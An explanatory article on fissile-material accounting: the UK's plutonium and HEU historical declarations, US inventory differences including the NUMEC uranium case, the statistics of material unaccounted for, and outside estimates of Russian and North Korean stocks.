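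The ministry's yearly tables of transfers to British sites add up to 7,510 kg, but its summary gives 7.50 tonnes, apparently because someone added figures that were already rounded. The 10 kg difference is more than one significant quantity.

### Where the extra plutonium could have come from

The ministry blamed poor and incomplete records from the 1950s and early 1960s, along with the measurement and sampling methods of the time. The most likely causes of a surplus are unrecorded receipts or overstated removals.

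If the whole 0.29-tonne error does date from those years, it was large for the time, at 11 percent of the roughly 2.7 tonnes that Sellafield delivered to Aldermaston up to March 1965. Yet the ministry considered Sellafield's accounts good for every period. If those accounts are right, the extra plutonium either came from somewhere else or never left Aldermaston. If Aldermaston had overestimated the plutonium in the residues by about 8 percent, that alone would produce the surplus, but the ministry did not test this or any other specific explanation.

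The 0.37 tonnes from unidentified sites is another weak point because it is larger than the discrepancy. If some of those early records duplicated deliveries already in Sellafield's accounts, the true receipts would be lower and the surplus larger, up to 0.66 tonnes. The records also did not establish the origin of 0.3 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium that the ministry had declared surplus to its needs. When a member of Parliament asked where it had come from, a minister replied in Hansard (2001) that it was impossible to identify the original source. This quantity is close to the discrepancy, but the accounts do not connect the two.

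Modern bookkeeping does not remove such gaps entirely. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2022/23* lists an apparent decrease of 25.2 kg of plutonium at Sellafield in one year. The Aldermaston surplus averages about 6 kg a year over 47 years, but Sellafield holds far more plutonium than Aldermaston ever did.

### The HEU account

The ministry published its second report, the six-page *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium*, on 22 March 2006, according to the Acronym Institute. The ministry said it had withheld much of the detail to protect information on warhead design and submarine performance. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reproduces the main figures, which show that Britain had acquired 26.36 tonnes of HEU since the 1940s and removed 4.72 tonnes, leaving an expected stock of 21.64 tonnes. The audit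 of 31 March 2002 found 21.86 tonnes, an "apparent gain" of 0.22 tonnes. To explain the difference, the ministry again cited missing records, surviving records that were hard to interpret, and inaccurate early measurements.

| | Plutonium | HEU |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | +0.29 tonnes | +0.22 tonnes |
| Share of recorded acquisitions | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Share of expected stock | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Significant quantities | about 36 | about 8, if the HEU was 93% enriched |

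Calculating the last figure requires an assumption because the ministry did not publish the average enrichment of its HEU. The audited HEU stock was 0.22 tonnes larger than the book stock. Wood and colleagues print the difference with a plus sign but mistakenly interpret it as 0.22 tonnes less HEU on hand, and their table wrongly gives 0.022.

Outsiders know much less about what the HEU figures mean than about the plutonium figures, even though the percentages make the HEU account look more accurate. The declared HEU stock hardly changed between 1998 and 2002, although submarines were burning HEU throughout. The panel estimates that they consumed about 0.7 tonnes in the eight years after 2002, so they should have used about 0.3 tonnes in those four years. The panel suggested that the ministry may count naval fuel at its original HEU content, however much the reactor has burned. If so, the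 4.72 tonnes of removals are hard to explain, because the panel can account for that total only by attributing 3.3 tonnes to submarine reactors, along with 0.7 tonnes each to nuclear tests and research reactors. Alternatively, new deliveries from the United States might have replaced what the submarines burned. The ministry has not published enough to decide between these explanations, and the amount in question is larger than the discrepancy it reported.

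### Two countries' books

Britain and the United States have exchanged nuclear material under their 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, so an error or undisclosed figure in one country's accounts affects the other's. Between 1960 and 1979, Britain sent the United States 5.37 tonnes of plutonium and received 6.7 kg of tritium and 7.5 tonnes of HEU, the HEU figure being one the Department of Energy later reported. The plutonium went in three batches, Barters A, B and C, of 0.5, 4.1 and 0.8 tonnes. A and C came from the military reactors, and part of B came from civil power stations.

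In 1964 the United States promised not to make weapons with plutonium from British civil reactors. The ministry considered it extremely unlikely that any had gone into weapons before then, but thought it could never be certain from its records. Sellafield had reprocessed fuel from different reactors together, so its accounts could show how much plutonium each customer was owed but not which reactor had made it. The ministry compared this to a bank, which keeps each customer's balance correct without following individual notes.

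Britain also classes plutonium as weapon-grade if it contains up to 8 percent plutonium-240, while the American limit is 7 percent. A batch with 7.5 percent would therefore change from weapon-grade to fuel-grade when shipped from Britain to the United States. Anyone adding up weapon-grade plutonium from both national accounts has to correct for this difference.

The British account also disclosed an exchange, previously unknown outside government, in which the United Kingdom and the United States each sent the other 0.47 tonnes of plutonium. The details remain classified. The panel notes that the exchange does not appear in the American declaration of 1996 and suggests that one country may have lent plutonium to the other. The two transfers cancel out, so they do not affect the British discrepancy, but each represents nearly 60 significant quantities that outsiders cannot match to an American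 entry.

HEU is even harder to account for. In the early 1980s, Britain originally planned to make part of its military HEU at Capenhurst and buy the rest. Hansard (1982) records a new plan in which Capenhurst would enrich natural uranium to an intermediate level and American plants would finish the enrichment. In Hansard (1985), a minister expected this arrangement to meet all foreseeable British defence needs. HEU made this way contains separative work from both countries, so if both counted it as their own production, a world total would include it twice.

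The British account does not separate HEU made in Britain from American deliveries, so the panel estimated the split from American figures. The United States reported that 32.2 tonnes of uranium-235 in HEU had left its stock through foreign transfers and classified transactions, of which 18.6 tonnes went into civil research reactor fuel. That leaves up to 13.6 tonnes for military purposes. France received about half a tonne, and virtually all the rest apparently went to Britain. At 93 percent enrichment, Britain's share would be about 14 tonnes of HEU, more than half of all the HEU it acquired. Britain would then have produced the remaining 12 tonnes or so itself, or about 10 tonnes if the American HEU averaged only 80 percent enrichment.

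### What outsiders had estimated

Before the declaration, independent analysts estimated that Britain had produced 4 to 5 tonnes of HEU, less than half of either remainder. They had only scattered statements about Capenhurst's capacity, whereas the American government had published the yearly separative work of its plants.

The panel tried again in 2010. It assumed that the plant started in 1954 with a capacity of 125,000 SWU a year, grew steadily between 1956 and 1959 to 400,000, and made HEU until the end of 1961. This gave 9 to 13 tonnes, depending on the enrichment of the product and the tails. The new range fits the remainder from the British account, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the panel had not already known the declared total. The panel considered the public information insufficient for an accurate independent estimate. Even the starting date is uncertain,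 as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) gives it as 1955. One year at the initial capacity would have produced about 0.6 tonnes of weapon-grade HEU, nearly three times the official discrepancy.

There is no official total for plutonium production, but physical evidence could provide a total to check outside estimates against. Calder Hall and Chapelcross are Magnox reactors with graphite cores, like Trawsfynydd, where the graphite method passed its blind test. Because Chapelcross also made tritium, the result there would be an upper limit. The method would also count all grades of plutonium, so the weapon-grade share would still have to come from the ministry's records.

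In *Balancing the Books*, Acton and his co-authors (2010) credited Britain with releasing more information about its fissile stocks than any state except the United States. They still found significant uncertainties, partly because Britain's transactions with the United States were classified. They wanted more detailed reports and saw the decommissioning of the production sites as a chance for international verification.

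The UK Ministry of Defence's auditors spent eighteen months on the plutonium account, with security clearance, access to the archives, and staff at both ends of most transfers. Even so, the ministry's summary, *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, concluded that no state with a past weapons programme would ever be able to account for all its fissile material with absolute accuracy. The government regarded such accounts as a way of building confidence and showing good faith, and described the plutonium review as "strong corroboration" of the declared stock. A surplus supports the claim that nothing was missing on paper, but an inspector who did not already trust the ministry would also have to accept its explanation of the surplus, because the records that could have confirmed it were missing.

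Britain may soon have new production to account for. On 29 June 2026 Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, announced that the British government had asked it to help resume making reactor fuel for defence purposes. British submarines run on weapon-grade HEU, so the panel argues that, for its 1995 promise to stop producing fissile material for weapons to remain credible, Britain would have to show that none of the new material goes into warheads.

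## What does material unaccounted for mean?

The American shortfall of plutonium and the British surplus are both inventory differences. American agencies called such a gap "material unaccounted for" (MUF) until 1978, when they renamed it "inventory difference" but kept calculating it the same way. The IAEA still uses MUF. Older American figures need care because, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, MUF sometimes included ordinary process losses and material removed for laboratory analysis. Accountants have since removed most of these amounts from the figures.

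For one plant over one accounting period,

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − measured closing stock

The first three terms give the book stock, so a positive result is an apparent loss and a negative result is an apparent gain. This sign convention is the reverse of the British ministry's.

Suppose a plutonium plant closes its books at the end of a month:

| Term | Measured (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
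|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 | 0.5 |
| Receipts | 200 | 1.0 |
| Removals, including waste | 190 | 1.5 |
| Closing stock | 109 | 0.7 |

The inventory difference is 100 + 200 − 190 − 109 = 1 kg. If the four errors are independent, their squares add:

σ = √(0.5² + 1.0² + 1.5² + 0.7²) ≈ 2.0 kg

The apparent loss is only half the standard error. If nothing were missing, the result would fall within 2 kg of zero about two times in three, and within 100 grams of zero only about one time in 25. So a plant that reported exactly zero every month would deserve more scrutiny than one that reported small gains and losses.

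A zero result also does not prove that nothing was taken. If a thief removed 2 kg, measurement errors would still bring the difference to zero or below about one time in six. A thief who could alter the records could hide the loss without relying on measurement error, by overstating the month's waste by 2 kg.

### Testing a difference

Inspectors first assume that nothing is missing and calculate how large a difference measurement error alone could produce. They then set an alarm threshold that error would seldom exceed. If they accept false alarms in 5 percent of balances, the threshold is

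1.65σ ≈ 3.3 kg

A real loss of 3.3 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because errors are as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it. To catch a loss 95 percent of the time, it would have to be twice as large:

1.65σ + 1.65σ = 3.3σ ≈ 6.6 kg

This plant could therefore expect to notice the loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg, within a single month, provided the records were honest.

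A slow theft is harder to catch. If someone took half a kilogram a month, the monthly alarm would sound 8 percent of the time, only slightly more often than with no theft. Adding up the year's balances removes some of the error, since each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. But the errors in receipts and removals accumulate, and the standard error for the year is about 6.3 kg. The alarm threshold would then be 10.4 kg, and a theft of 6 kg over the year would set off the alarm about one time in four. Even so, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates privately held nuclear material in the United States, considers physical inventories the most reliable way to detect protracted losses. For timely warning, it relies on faster checks, such as monitoring the process and individual items.

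The U.S. Department of Energy investigates differences outside its statistical limits and may shut an operation down until staff have resolved them. Staff also look for security breaches over the same period. If they find none, the department considers theft less likely, though it acknowledges that theft could still explain a small difference.

### Why large plants are harder to check

If the example plant were ten times larger and every percentage error stayed the same, the standard error would be 20 kg and the alarm threshold 33 kg, or about four significant quantities. Someone would have to take about 66 kg, over eight significant quantities, before inspectors could count on noticing.

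Whether the percentage stays the same depends on the kind of error. Suppose the larger plant receives 2,000 kg in a thousand containers. If each measurement has its own random error of 1 percent, or 20 grams, the errors largely cancel and the total is uncertain by only 0.6 kg. If the scale reads 1 percent high every time, the total is wrong by 20 kg, and dividing the same material among more containers doesn't reduce the error. Small amounts of plutonium that go unmeasured in waste have a similar effect, because they always shift the difference towards an apparent loss.

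The department found the largest plutonium differences at the plants with the highest throughput, and took this as a sign that measurement was mostly responsible. That inference is reasonable, but a thief could also hide a loss most easily at a large plant.

### The American differences

The department's plutonium difference of 2.8 tonnes in 1994 equalled 350 significant quantities. About 68 percent of it arose before the late 1960s, when the department had poorer instruments and calculations of how much plutonium its reactors made. The department also blamed material stuck in equipment, unmeasured spills, waste of uneven composition, and errors in recording and rounding.

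By 2009 the difference had fallen to 2.4 tonnes, because crews cleaning out old buildings had recovered 0.3 tonnes at Rocky Flats, the former weapons plant in Colorado, and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford. The Department of Energy expected much of the remainder to be waste that its records had understated. Rocky Flats recorded sending 332.5 kg of plutonium to Idaho for burial between 1954 and 1970, but a joint study by the two sites put the amount at 1,101 kg. Counting the extra 769 kg would reduce the national difference to about 1.6 tonnes, but the department's 2012 balance did not yet include it. The 1,101 kg is an estimate, since workers in the 1950s and 1960s could not measure the contents of waste containers well.

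Waste estimates can also be too high. The department had written off 7.8 tonnes of plutonium as waste by 2009, while the Institute for Policy Studies estimated that 12.7 tonnes had been discarded. If that estimate were right and all the discarded plutonium had once been on the department's books, the extra 4.9 tonnes would turn an apparent loss of 2.4 tonnes into an apparent gain of 2.5. The country would then have made more plutonium than it declared, or would hold less than it thought.

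For HEU, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* gives a difference of 3.2 tonnes from 1945 to September 1996, half of it at government sites and half at commercial ones. This is the weight of uranium-235 alone, equal to 128 significant quantities. The national total combines gains and losses:

| Site | Difference (kg of uranium-235) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | 1,017 | 41 |
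| Portsmouth enrichment plant | 353 | 14 |
| NUMEC, Apollo | 345 | 14 |
| Nuclear Fuel Services | 325 | 13 |
| Rocky Flats | 308 | 12 |
| Savannah River | −422 | 17 |

Apparent losses at the government sites add up to about 2.05 tonnes, but gains, almost all at Savannah River, reduce the total to 1.6 tonnes. The total leaves out the uranium inside the diffusion cascades, where operators could not separate the small share of HEU from the rest. Some HEU certainly stayed in the equipment. Production stopped in 1992, but *Highly Enriched Uranium* lists output for 1993 to 1996, which was residue that workers had removed from the equipment.

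Poor records added to the uncertainty. Many accounts from before 1969 survive only as summaries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, and some sites had not recorded HEU separately from LEU. The department also had to use documents that earlier staff had compiled for other purposes. *Highly Enriched Uranium* explains that the department's HEU balance closes exactly, with 620.3 tonnes of uranium-235 both in the books and in stock, because the department had already entered the 3.2-tonne difference as a removal. When the department did the same balance for all the uranium in HEU, it found 9.6 tonnes more in stock than in the books, probably because it lacked early records of blending at Y-12.

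### The uranium missing from Apollo

Zalman Shapiro, a chemist who had worked on the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, founded the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) in 1957. The company made reactor fuel from government-owned uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a predecessor of the Department of Energy, gave such firms considerable freedom in how they accounted for material. It had reasoned in 1955 that companies would look after material they had to pay for, and that criminal penalties would deter theft.

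The General Accounting Office (1967), Congress's auditor, reported that government surveyors had repeatedly found the accounts at Apollo inadequate. In 1962 the surveyors learned that the plant had gone fourteen months without an inventory and could not trace losses to particular processes. In 1964 they found more uranium than NUMEC was accountable for under some of its contracts, and learned that its staff had mixed scrap from different customers. That September, an inventory for a contract to supply fuel for a nuclear rocket found 185.8 kg of uranium. The books showed 274.2 kg, leaving a shortfall of 88.4 kg, although the plant was still processing material at the time.

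NUMEC could not account for a large quantity of uranium when it prepared to close the rocket contract in spring 1965. In November the AEC sent its own team, which concluded that 178 kg of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant opened. Known processes could explain about 84 kg. The remaining 93.8 kg, nearly four significant quantities, had no known explanation.

The auditors' figures up to the end of 1966 show the inventory equation at work, with an opening stock of zero:

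21,750 − 19,865 − 1,625 = 260 kg of uranium-235

That was 1.2 percent of everything the plant had received, and it included ordinary process losses. Whether measurement error could explain the shortfall depends on how large the errors were, and the plant's records were too poor to determine that. If receipts, shipments and closing stock each had an independent error of 1 percent, the standard error would be about 295 kg and the shortfall would be unremarkable. With errors of 0.5 percent, the shortfall would just exceed the 5 percent alarm threshold, and with errors of 0.2 percent, it would be more than four standard errors.

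There is a good case that the uranium was lost in ordinary processing. NUMEC called the rocket work "extremely dirty and dusty", and an official at Westinghouse, the customer, confirmed that nobody had enough experience with the process to judge its losses. In spring 1967, about half of the plant's uranium inventory was scrap residue. NUMEC paid for the missing uranium but argued that the AEC had underestimated process losses. *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017) raised the possibility that the uranium lies in the company's old waste dump, and that only digging it up would settle the question. Nuclear Fuel Services had almost as large a cumulative difference as Apollo, although the national table does not show how much uranium each plant handled.

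The evidence that someone diverted the uranium to Israel's weapons programme comes mostly from outside the material accounts. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* collects declassified documents on Shapiro's contacts with Israeli officials, including intelligence officers, and on a joint company that NUMEC formed with Israel's atomic energy commission. Four Israelis with intelligence ties visited the plant in September 1968. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in early 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like HEU canisters onto a truck, with papers for a ship to Israel. He said this fifteen years after the event, and after a later owner of the plant had fired him.

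The most important claim is that the CIA found traces of HEU near Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex, by 1968. Glenn Seaborg, a former AEC chairman, recorded in his diary in 1978 that the uranium came from the Portsmouth plant. If it was 97.7 percent enriched, as Mattson believes, it was made for American naval reactors, and NUMEC processed such fuel. But the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that government investigators saw no meaningful correlation between the traces and NUMEC's uranium. Mattson disputes this. The department's list of commercial plants also includes naval fuel plants run by two other companies, so a Portsmouth signature alone would not show that the uranium came through Apollo. The CIA has not released the analysis.

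No official inquiry settled the question. In February 1966 AEC staff advised the commissioners to say that they had no evidence of diversion but could not rule it out. The staff also admitted that their accounting system depended on companies being honest, so a company working with a foreign government could ship more than it recorded. The FBI interviewed Shapiro that June about his foreign ties but did not ask him about the missing uranium. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover stopped a further investigation in 1969. The attorney general opened a criminal inquiry in 1976, but the Justice Department never prosecuted Shapiro.

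In 1967, the General Accounting Office could not establish where the uranium had gone, because of the state of the records. A second review, secret until 2010, did not resolve the question either, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010). Politics may have affected the later inquiries. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says the White House feared in the 1970s that any suggestion of Israeli theft would reach the headlines. Gilinsky's *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* calls the case a theft by Israel without qualification, while Mattson considers the evidence strong but "not incontrovertible". Mattson's wording fits the public record better, since the laboratory results that might decide the matter remain secret.

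### Production uncertainty and the inventory difference

An inventory difference is easily confused with production uncertainty, which is the likely error in the estimate of how much a state made. Wood and colleagues list Russia's plutonium with an uncertainty of 8 tonnes and America's with an inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes. These figures do not show that American production is three times better known, because the Department of Energy's 1996 account gave no statistical error for production.

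A state's inventory difference can be small even when its production figure has a large error. Suppose a state made 100 tonnes of plutonium, used or discarded 10 and has 90 in store, but its reactor logs overstate production by 5 tonnes. Its accountants would find an inventory difference of 5 tonnes. If they then concluded that old waste contained 5 tonnes more than recorded, the difference would fall to zero, but the production figure would still be 5 tonnes too high. The American waste revisions may well be correct, but the smaller difference they would produce is no evidence that the declared 103.4 tonnes is right. A state that left the same material out of both its production and its stock would also have a difference of zero.

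Corrections to official production totals can be far larger than the inventory difference. *Highly Enriched Uranium* corrected American HEU production from 994 to 1,045.4 tonnes. At the average enrichment of all American HEU, the extra 51.4 tonnes would contain about 42 tonnes of uranium-235, or 13 times the inventory difference.

Production uncertainty also persists as a state disarms. Wood and colleagues write the variance of the remaining weapons material, which is the square of its standard error, as the sum of the variances of production, tests, losses and other uses, with corrections where the errors are related. If production is uncertain by 8 tonnes and each of the other three terms by 1 tonne, the total uncertainty is

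√(8² + 1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 8.2 tonnes

Measuring the other terms perfectly would barely improve the result. In a projection of complete Russian disarmament by 2050, current uncertainty would leave a window of more than a decade in which the last weapons plutonium could have been eliminated. Sampling the graphite of every production reactor would narrow that window to about three years.

They estimated the error of such a sampling programme at 1.45 tonnes out of 145, treating each reactor's error as independent. But in their earlier calculation for a single reactor, the largest error was 2.4 percent, which came from nuclear cross-sections, and similar reactors would share much of it. If all thirteen reactors shared it fully, the total would be uncertain by about 3.5 tonnes, more than the whole American plutonium difference.

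## How are stocks estimated for states that have published no accounts?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) have never published an account of the fissile material they made for weapons, so outside analysts have no official totals to compare with their estimates. They also have far less operating data than the US government released about Hanford and Savannah River, so they rely on satellite images, photographs in state media, memoirs and reactor physics.

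The International Panel on Fissile Materials collects the resulting figures every year. Its tables for the beginning of 2025 are an appendix to *World nuclear forces* by Kristensen and Korda (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The panel's summary, *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), gives a world total of about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them.

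### Reactor heat

Analysts who estimate plutonium from reactor heat can use satellite images to work out how many days a reactor ran, because a running reactor must release heat. At Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, the government demolished the oldest plutonium reactor's cooling tower in June 2008, so analysts now look for warm water leaving the site. They used satellite images of hot water to date the start of a newer reactor there to October 2023 (Park and Glaser, 2024, *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production*).

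Each image records only one moment. Suppose an analyst has 20 clear images from a year, and warm water is visible in 15 of them. The best estimate is that the reactor ran 75 percent of the time, with a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 10 percentage points

This alone makes the plutonium estimate uncertain by 13 percent. The reactor's power is also hard to estimate from the images, since a reactor at half power still discharges warm water. Analysts usually take the power from the reactor's design or from the owner's statements.

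### Krypton-85 from reprocessing

When a reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel, it releases gases, including krypton-85. About three fissions in a thousand produce this isotope, which hardly reacts with anything and has a half-life of nearly 11 years. At roughly one fission per plutonium atom, separating 8 kg of plutonium releases about 9 grams of krypton-85. Analysts who measure the gas downwind, and know how much the air has diluted it, can estimate how much plutonium was separated.

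Wood and colleagues list sampling for krypton gas among the methods for reprocessing plants. It works best near a small plant with no others in the region. Civil plants also release large quantities of krypton, so analysts cannot isolate one state's military share from the total in the atmosphere. A state could also trap the gas, or store the fuel until much of the krypton had decayed.

### Enrichment capacity and uranium supply

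A centrifuge plant's capacity is the number of machines times the SWU each does in a year. The panel gives Pakistan's Kahuta plant 30,000 to 45,000 SWU per year. At 236 SWU per kilogram, that is enough for 127 to 191 kg of weapons HEU a year. At that rate, the 5.6 tonnes the panel thinks Pakistan has made would have taken 29 to 44 years. Pakistan has a second plant at Gadwal, but the panel has no capacity figure for it.

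Electricity use is a poor guide to a centrifuge plant's output, but a building's power supply can help identify it as a centrifuge plant. The IAEA, quoted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies' Beyond Parallel project, said that a new building at Yongbyon had "power supply and cooling capacity" similar to those of a known enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

Uranium supply sets an upper limit on how much HEU and plutonium a state can have made. One significant quantity of weapons HEU takes about 5 tonnes of natural uranium at 0.2 percent tails. Plutonium takes more. Each 50-tonne load of natural uranium in North Korea's old reactor has produced 12 to 28 kg of plutonium, so one significant quantity has taken 14 to 33 tonnes. The limit is loose because a state can import ore, draw on old stocks, or reuse tails and the uranium left after reprocessing.

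### Memoirs and weapon tests

Memoirs and official histories mainly supply dates, such as when a reactor reached full power or when a plant closed. Hui Zhang, whose estimates for China the panel uses, reconstructed much of the Chinese programme from such sources in Chinese. These accounts may contain errors of memory or omit what censors would object to, but one closing date can remove years of assumed production from an estimate.

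Analysts then subtract the material the state used in nuclear tests. For Pakistan, the panel deducts about 100 kg of HEU, or 2 percent of production. The deduction matters much more for a small plutonium programme such as North Korea's. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt subtract 22 kg of plutonium for four North Korean tests, more than a third of what was left after processing losses, although nobody outside the programme knows how much plutonium any of those devices contained.

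### Russia

Anatoli Diakov, a Russian physicist, added up the plutonium produced by the thirteen Soviet production reactors, using each reactor's power level in each period and how long it ran at that level. His total is about 145 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. At the 0.86 grams per megawatt-day that von Hippel and colleagues used for Hanford, this would correspond to about 169 terawatt-days of heat, roughly one and a half times their figure for Hanford and Savannah River together.

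Diakov estimated that 128 ± 8 tonnes remained in stock. According to Wood and colleagues, most of the error comes from the reactors' power levels and how long they ran at each. If the thirteen reactors made similar amounts and their errors are independent, an error of about 20 percent in each reactor's output would make the total wrong by about 8 tonnes. If they all share the same error, 5.5 percent in each would make the total wrong by that much.

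The panel now puts Russia's plutonium in or available for weapons at 88 ± 8 tonnes. The other 40 tonnes of Diakov's stock still exist, but Russia had promised not to use them in weapons:

128 = 88 + 25 + 15

The 25 tonnes fall under a 2010 agreement with the United States on disposing of surplus plutonium, and the 15 tonnes under a 1997 agreement on production reactors. Russia formally left the 2010 agreement in October 2025. If it has also dropped the pledge, which the panel considers possible, the plutonium available for weapons would rise by 28 percent to 113 tonnes without any new production. The panel's summary gives 116.1 tonnes for all Russian plutonium not available for weapons, but the components it lists add up to 106.1.

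HEU is much less certain. Pavel Podvig, one of the compilers of the panel's tables, estimated that the Soviet Union produced 1,250 tonnes, with an error of 120 tonnes. He started from the separative work done by the enrichment plants, about 400 million SWU, which he considered known to within 5 percent. At about 200 SWU per kilogram of HEU, that uncertainty is

0.05 × 400 million SWU ÷ 200 SWU/kg = 100,000 kg = 100 tonnes

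If the remaining errors are independent of this one, together they come to about 66 tonnes, since √(100² + 66²) ≈ 120. Removing all of them would reduce the uncertainty only from 120 to 100 tonnes.

A 5 percent error in the estimate of total separative work can become an 8 percent error in the estimate of HEU. Of a total of about 400 million SWU, making 1,250 tonnes of HEU would take about 250 million, and the other 150 million presumably went mainly into reactor fuel. If analysts know the fuel figures well, the whole error of 20 million SWU falls on the HEU. Russia's four enrichment sites, which now have a combined capacity of about 29 million SWU a year, could do that much work in about eight months.

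Podvig's production estimate implied that Russia had 737 tonnes of HEU left in 2011, after years of blending it down for reactor fuel. The panel now estimates that Russia has 672 tonnes in or available for weapons, with the same error of 120 tonnes. That error is larger than the panel's estimate of the combined HEU stocks of all other nuclear-armed states except the United States, about 75 to 80 tonnes. The panel says its figure may be too low because it assumes that all Soviet HEU production stopped in 1988. Russia has in fact continued to make HEU for civil and non-weapon military uses.

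### North Korea's plutonium to 2020

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt modelled each production campaign of the old Yongbyon reactor, which has a graphite core and is rated at 5 megawatts electrical. For the campaigns since 2003, they based their lower estimate on a thermal power of 20 megawatts, with the reactor producing 70 percent of its maximum possible heat over the campaign, and their higher estimate on 25 megawatts at 80 percent. These assumptions give an average thermal power of 14 to 20 megawatts, or 11,200 to 16,000 megawatt-days over the roughly 800 days from February 2003 to April 2005. Their simulation gives 10.6 to 15.0 kg of plutonium for that campaign, or about 0.95 grams per megawatt-day.

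| Step | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Campaign of 1986–1994 | 27.6 ± 1.8 |
| Campaign of 2003–2005 | 12.8 ± 2.2 |
| Campaign of 2005–2007 | 12.1 ± 2.0 |
| Campaign of 2013–2015 | 12.1 ± 2.0 |
| Campaign of 2016–2018 | 12.8 ± 2.2 |
| **Total produced by 2020** | **77.0 ± 9.9** |
| Lost in reprocessing (10%) | −7.7 |
| Lost in making metal (10% of the rest) | −6.9 |
| Used in four tests (6 + 6 + 5 + 5) | −22 |
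| **Stock in 2020** | **40.4 ± 8.0** |

The error grows from 13 percent of production to 20 percent of the stock, even though it includes no uncertainty about losses or tests. If each processing step had lost 5 percent instead of 10, the stock would be 47.5 kg, near the top of the stated range. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt assumed that North Korea's other two tests used only HEU.

The calculation for the first campaign relied on an older estimate that the fuel had produced between 500 and 700 megawatt-days of heat per tonne. That range extends about 17 percent either side of its midpoint, which would suggest an error of about 4 kg instead of 1.8 kg.

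The history before 1994 is also in doubt. The reactor stopped for 70 to 100 days in 1989, and some analysts suspect that operators removed part or all of the fuel then. North Korea's 1992 declaration to the IAEA did not settle whether they had. If operators replaced the whole core in 1989 and again in 1994, the estimated stock rises to 45.7 ± 9.5 kg. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had estimated 36.5 ± 11.5 kg. All three ranges overlap, but the estimates rely on much of the same evidence, including what outsiders know about when the reactor ran.

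North Korea reportedly declared a stock of 37 kg in June 2008. Applying the model's assumptions to the three campaigns up to 2007 and deducting 6 kg for the first test gives 36.5 kg, close to the declared figure. However, the panel believes that North Korea removed the plutonium from the 2005–2007 campaign only in 2009. Without that plutonium, the model gives about 27 kg. The reported declaration either supports the model or contradicts it, depending on whether the 37 kg included plutonium still in spent fuel. Measuring isotope ratios in the reactor's graphite would be a better test, but inspectors would need access to the site.

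### North Korea since 2020

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. In November 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that the old reactor was probably still running, in its seventh irradiation cycle, according to Head Topics' *IAEA reports North Korea expands Yongbyon uranium enrichment plant* (2026). The 2020 estimate covers five cycles, so at least one more load of fuel has finished since then. India Strategic (2026) quotes an earlier statement by Grossi that the reprocessing plant was operating between January and September 2025. If the sixth load yielded about as much as each load since 2003, it would add 12 or 13 kg, or about 10 kg after losses, bringing the stock to about 50 kg. The panel's figure of 40 kg is for the beginning of 2025, so it excludes most or all of the plutonium separated that year.

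The newer reactor could add plutonium faster. It is cooled by ordinary water and has a thermal power of about 100 megawatts, four to five times that of the old one. Park and Glaser calculated that it could run at full power for about 200 days before plutonium-239 fell below 90 percent of the plutonium in its fuel, their threshold for weapon-grade. Replacing the whole core after each such run would produce about 15 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea*, as described by Open Nuclear Network, whose analyst co-wrote it, gives up to 20 kg a year if the fuel starts at 1.75 percent uranium-235 or less. Reaching 20 kg would require very quick refuelling, and the outages visible so far lasted several weeks, so 15 kg is a more realistic maximum.

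Actual output may have been far below these figures. In June 2024 the IAEA reported only intermittent discharges of cooling water from the reactor (UN News, *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access*, 2024). In *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025), the Institute for Science and International Security judged that the reactor had probably not reached full power and that its fuel might hold several kilograms of plutonium. Grossi said in November 2026 that the reactor had been operating since April. North Korea would also have to learn to reprocess ceramic fuel, which is harder to dissolve than the metal fuel it has used so far. And it might prefer to make tritium. Park and Glaser estimate that the reactor could produce 48 to 82 grams of tritium a year with lithium targets, and its plutonium would then not be weapon-grade.

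Uranium enrichment is now the larger source of uncertainty. North Korea showed its first plant at Yongbyon to visitors in 2010, and the panel estimates that plant's capacity at 8,000 to 16,000 SWU a year, enough for 34 to 68 kg of weapons HEU. The panel could find no reliable total for the country, so it extrapolated independent estimates to the start of 2025 and got a range of 330 to 1,860 kg.

New plants have made that capacity figure a poor guide. In June 2026 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un in an enrichment plant. The IAEA compared them with satellite images and identified the plant as a new two-storey building at Yongbyon (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification, reconstructed the layout from the photographs and the building's measurements. *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*, a summary by Open Nuclear Network, gives 28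 sets of linked centrifuges on two floors, about 9,184 machines. Outsiders cannot measure a machine's performance from a photograph, and each additional SWU per machine per year would add about 38 kg of HEU to the plant's annual capacity.

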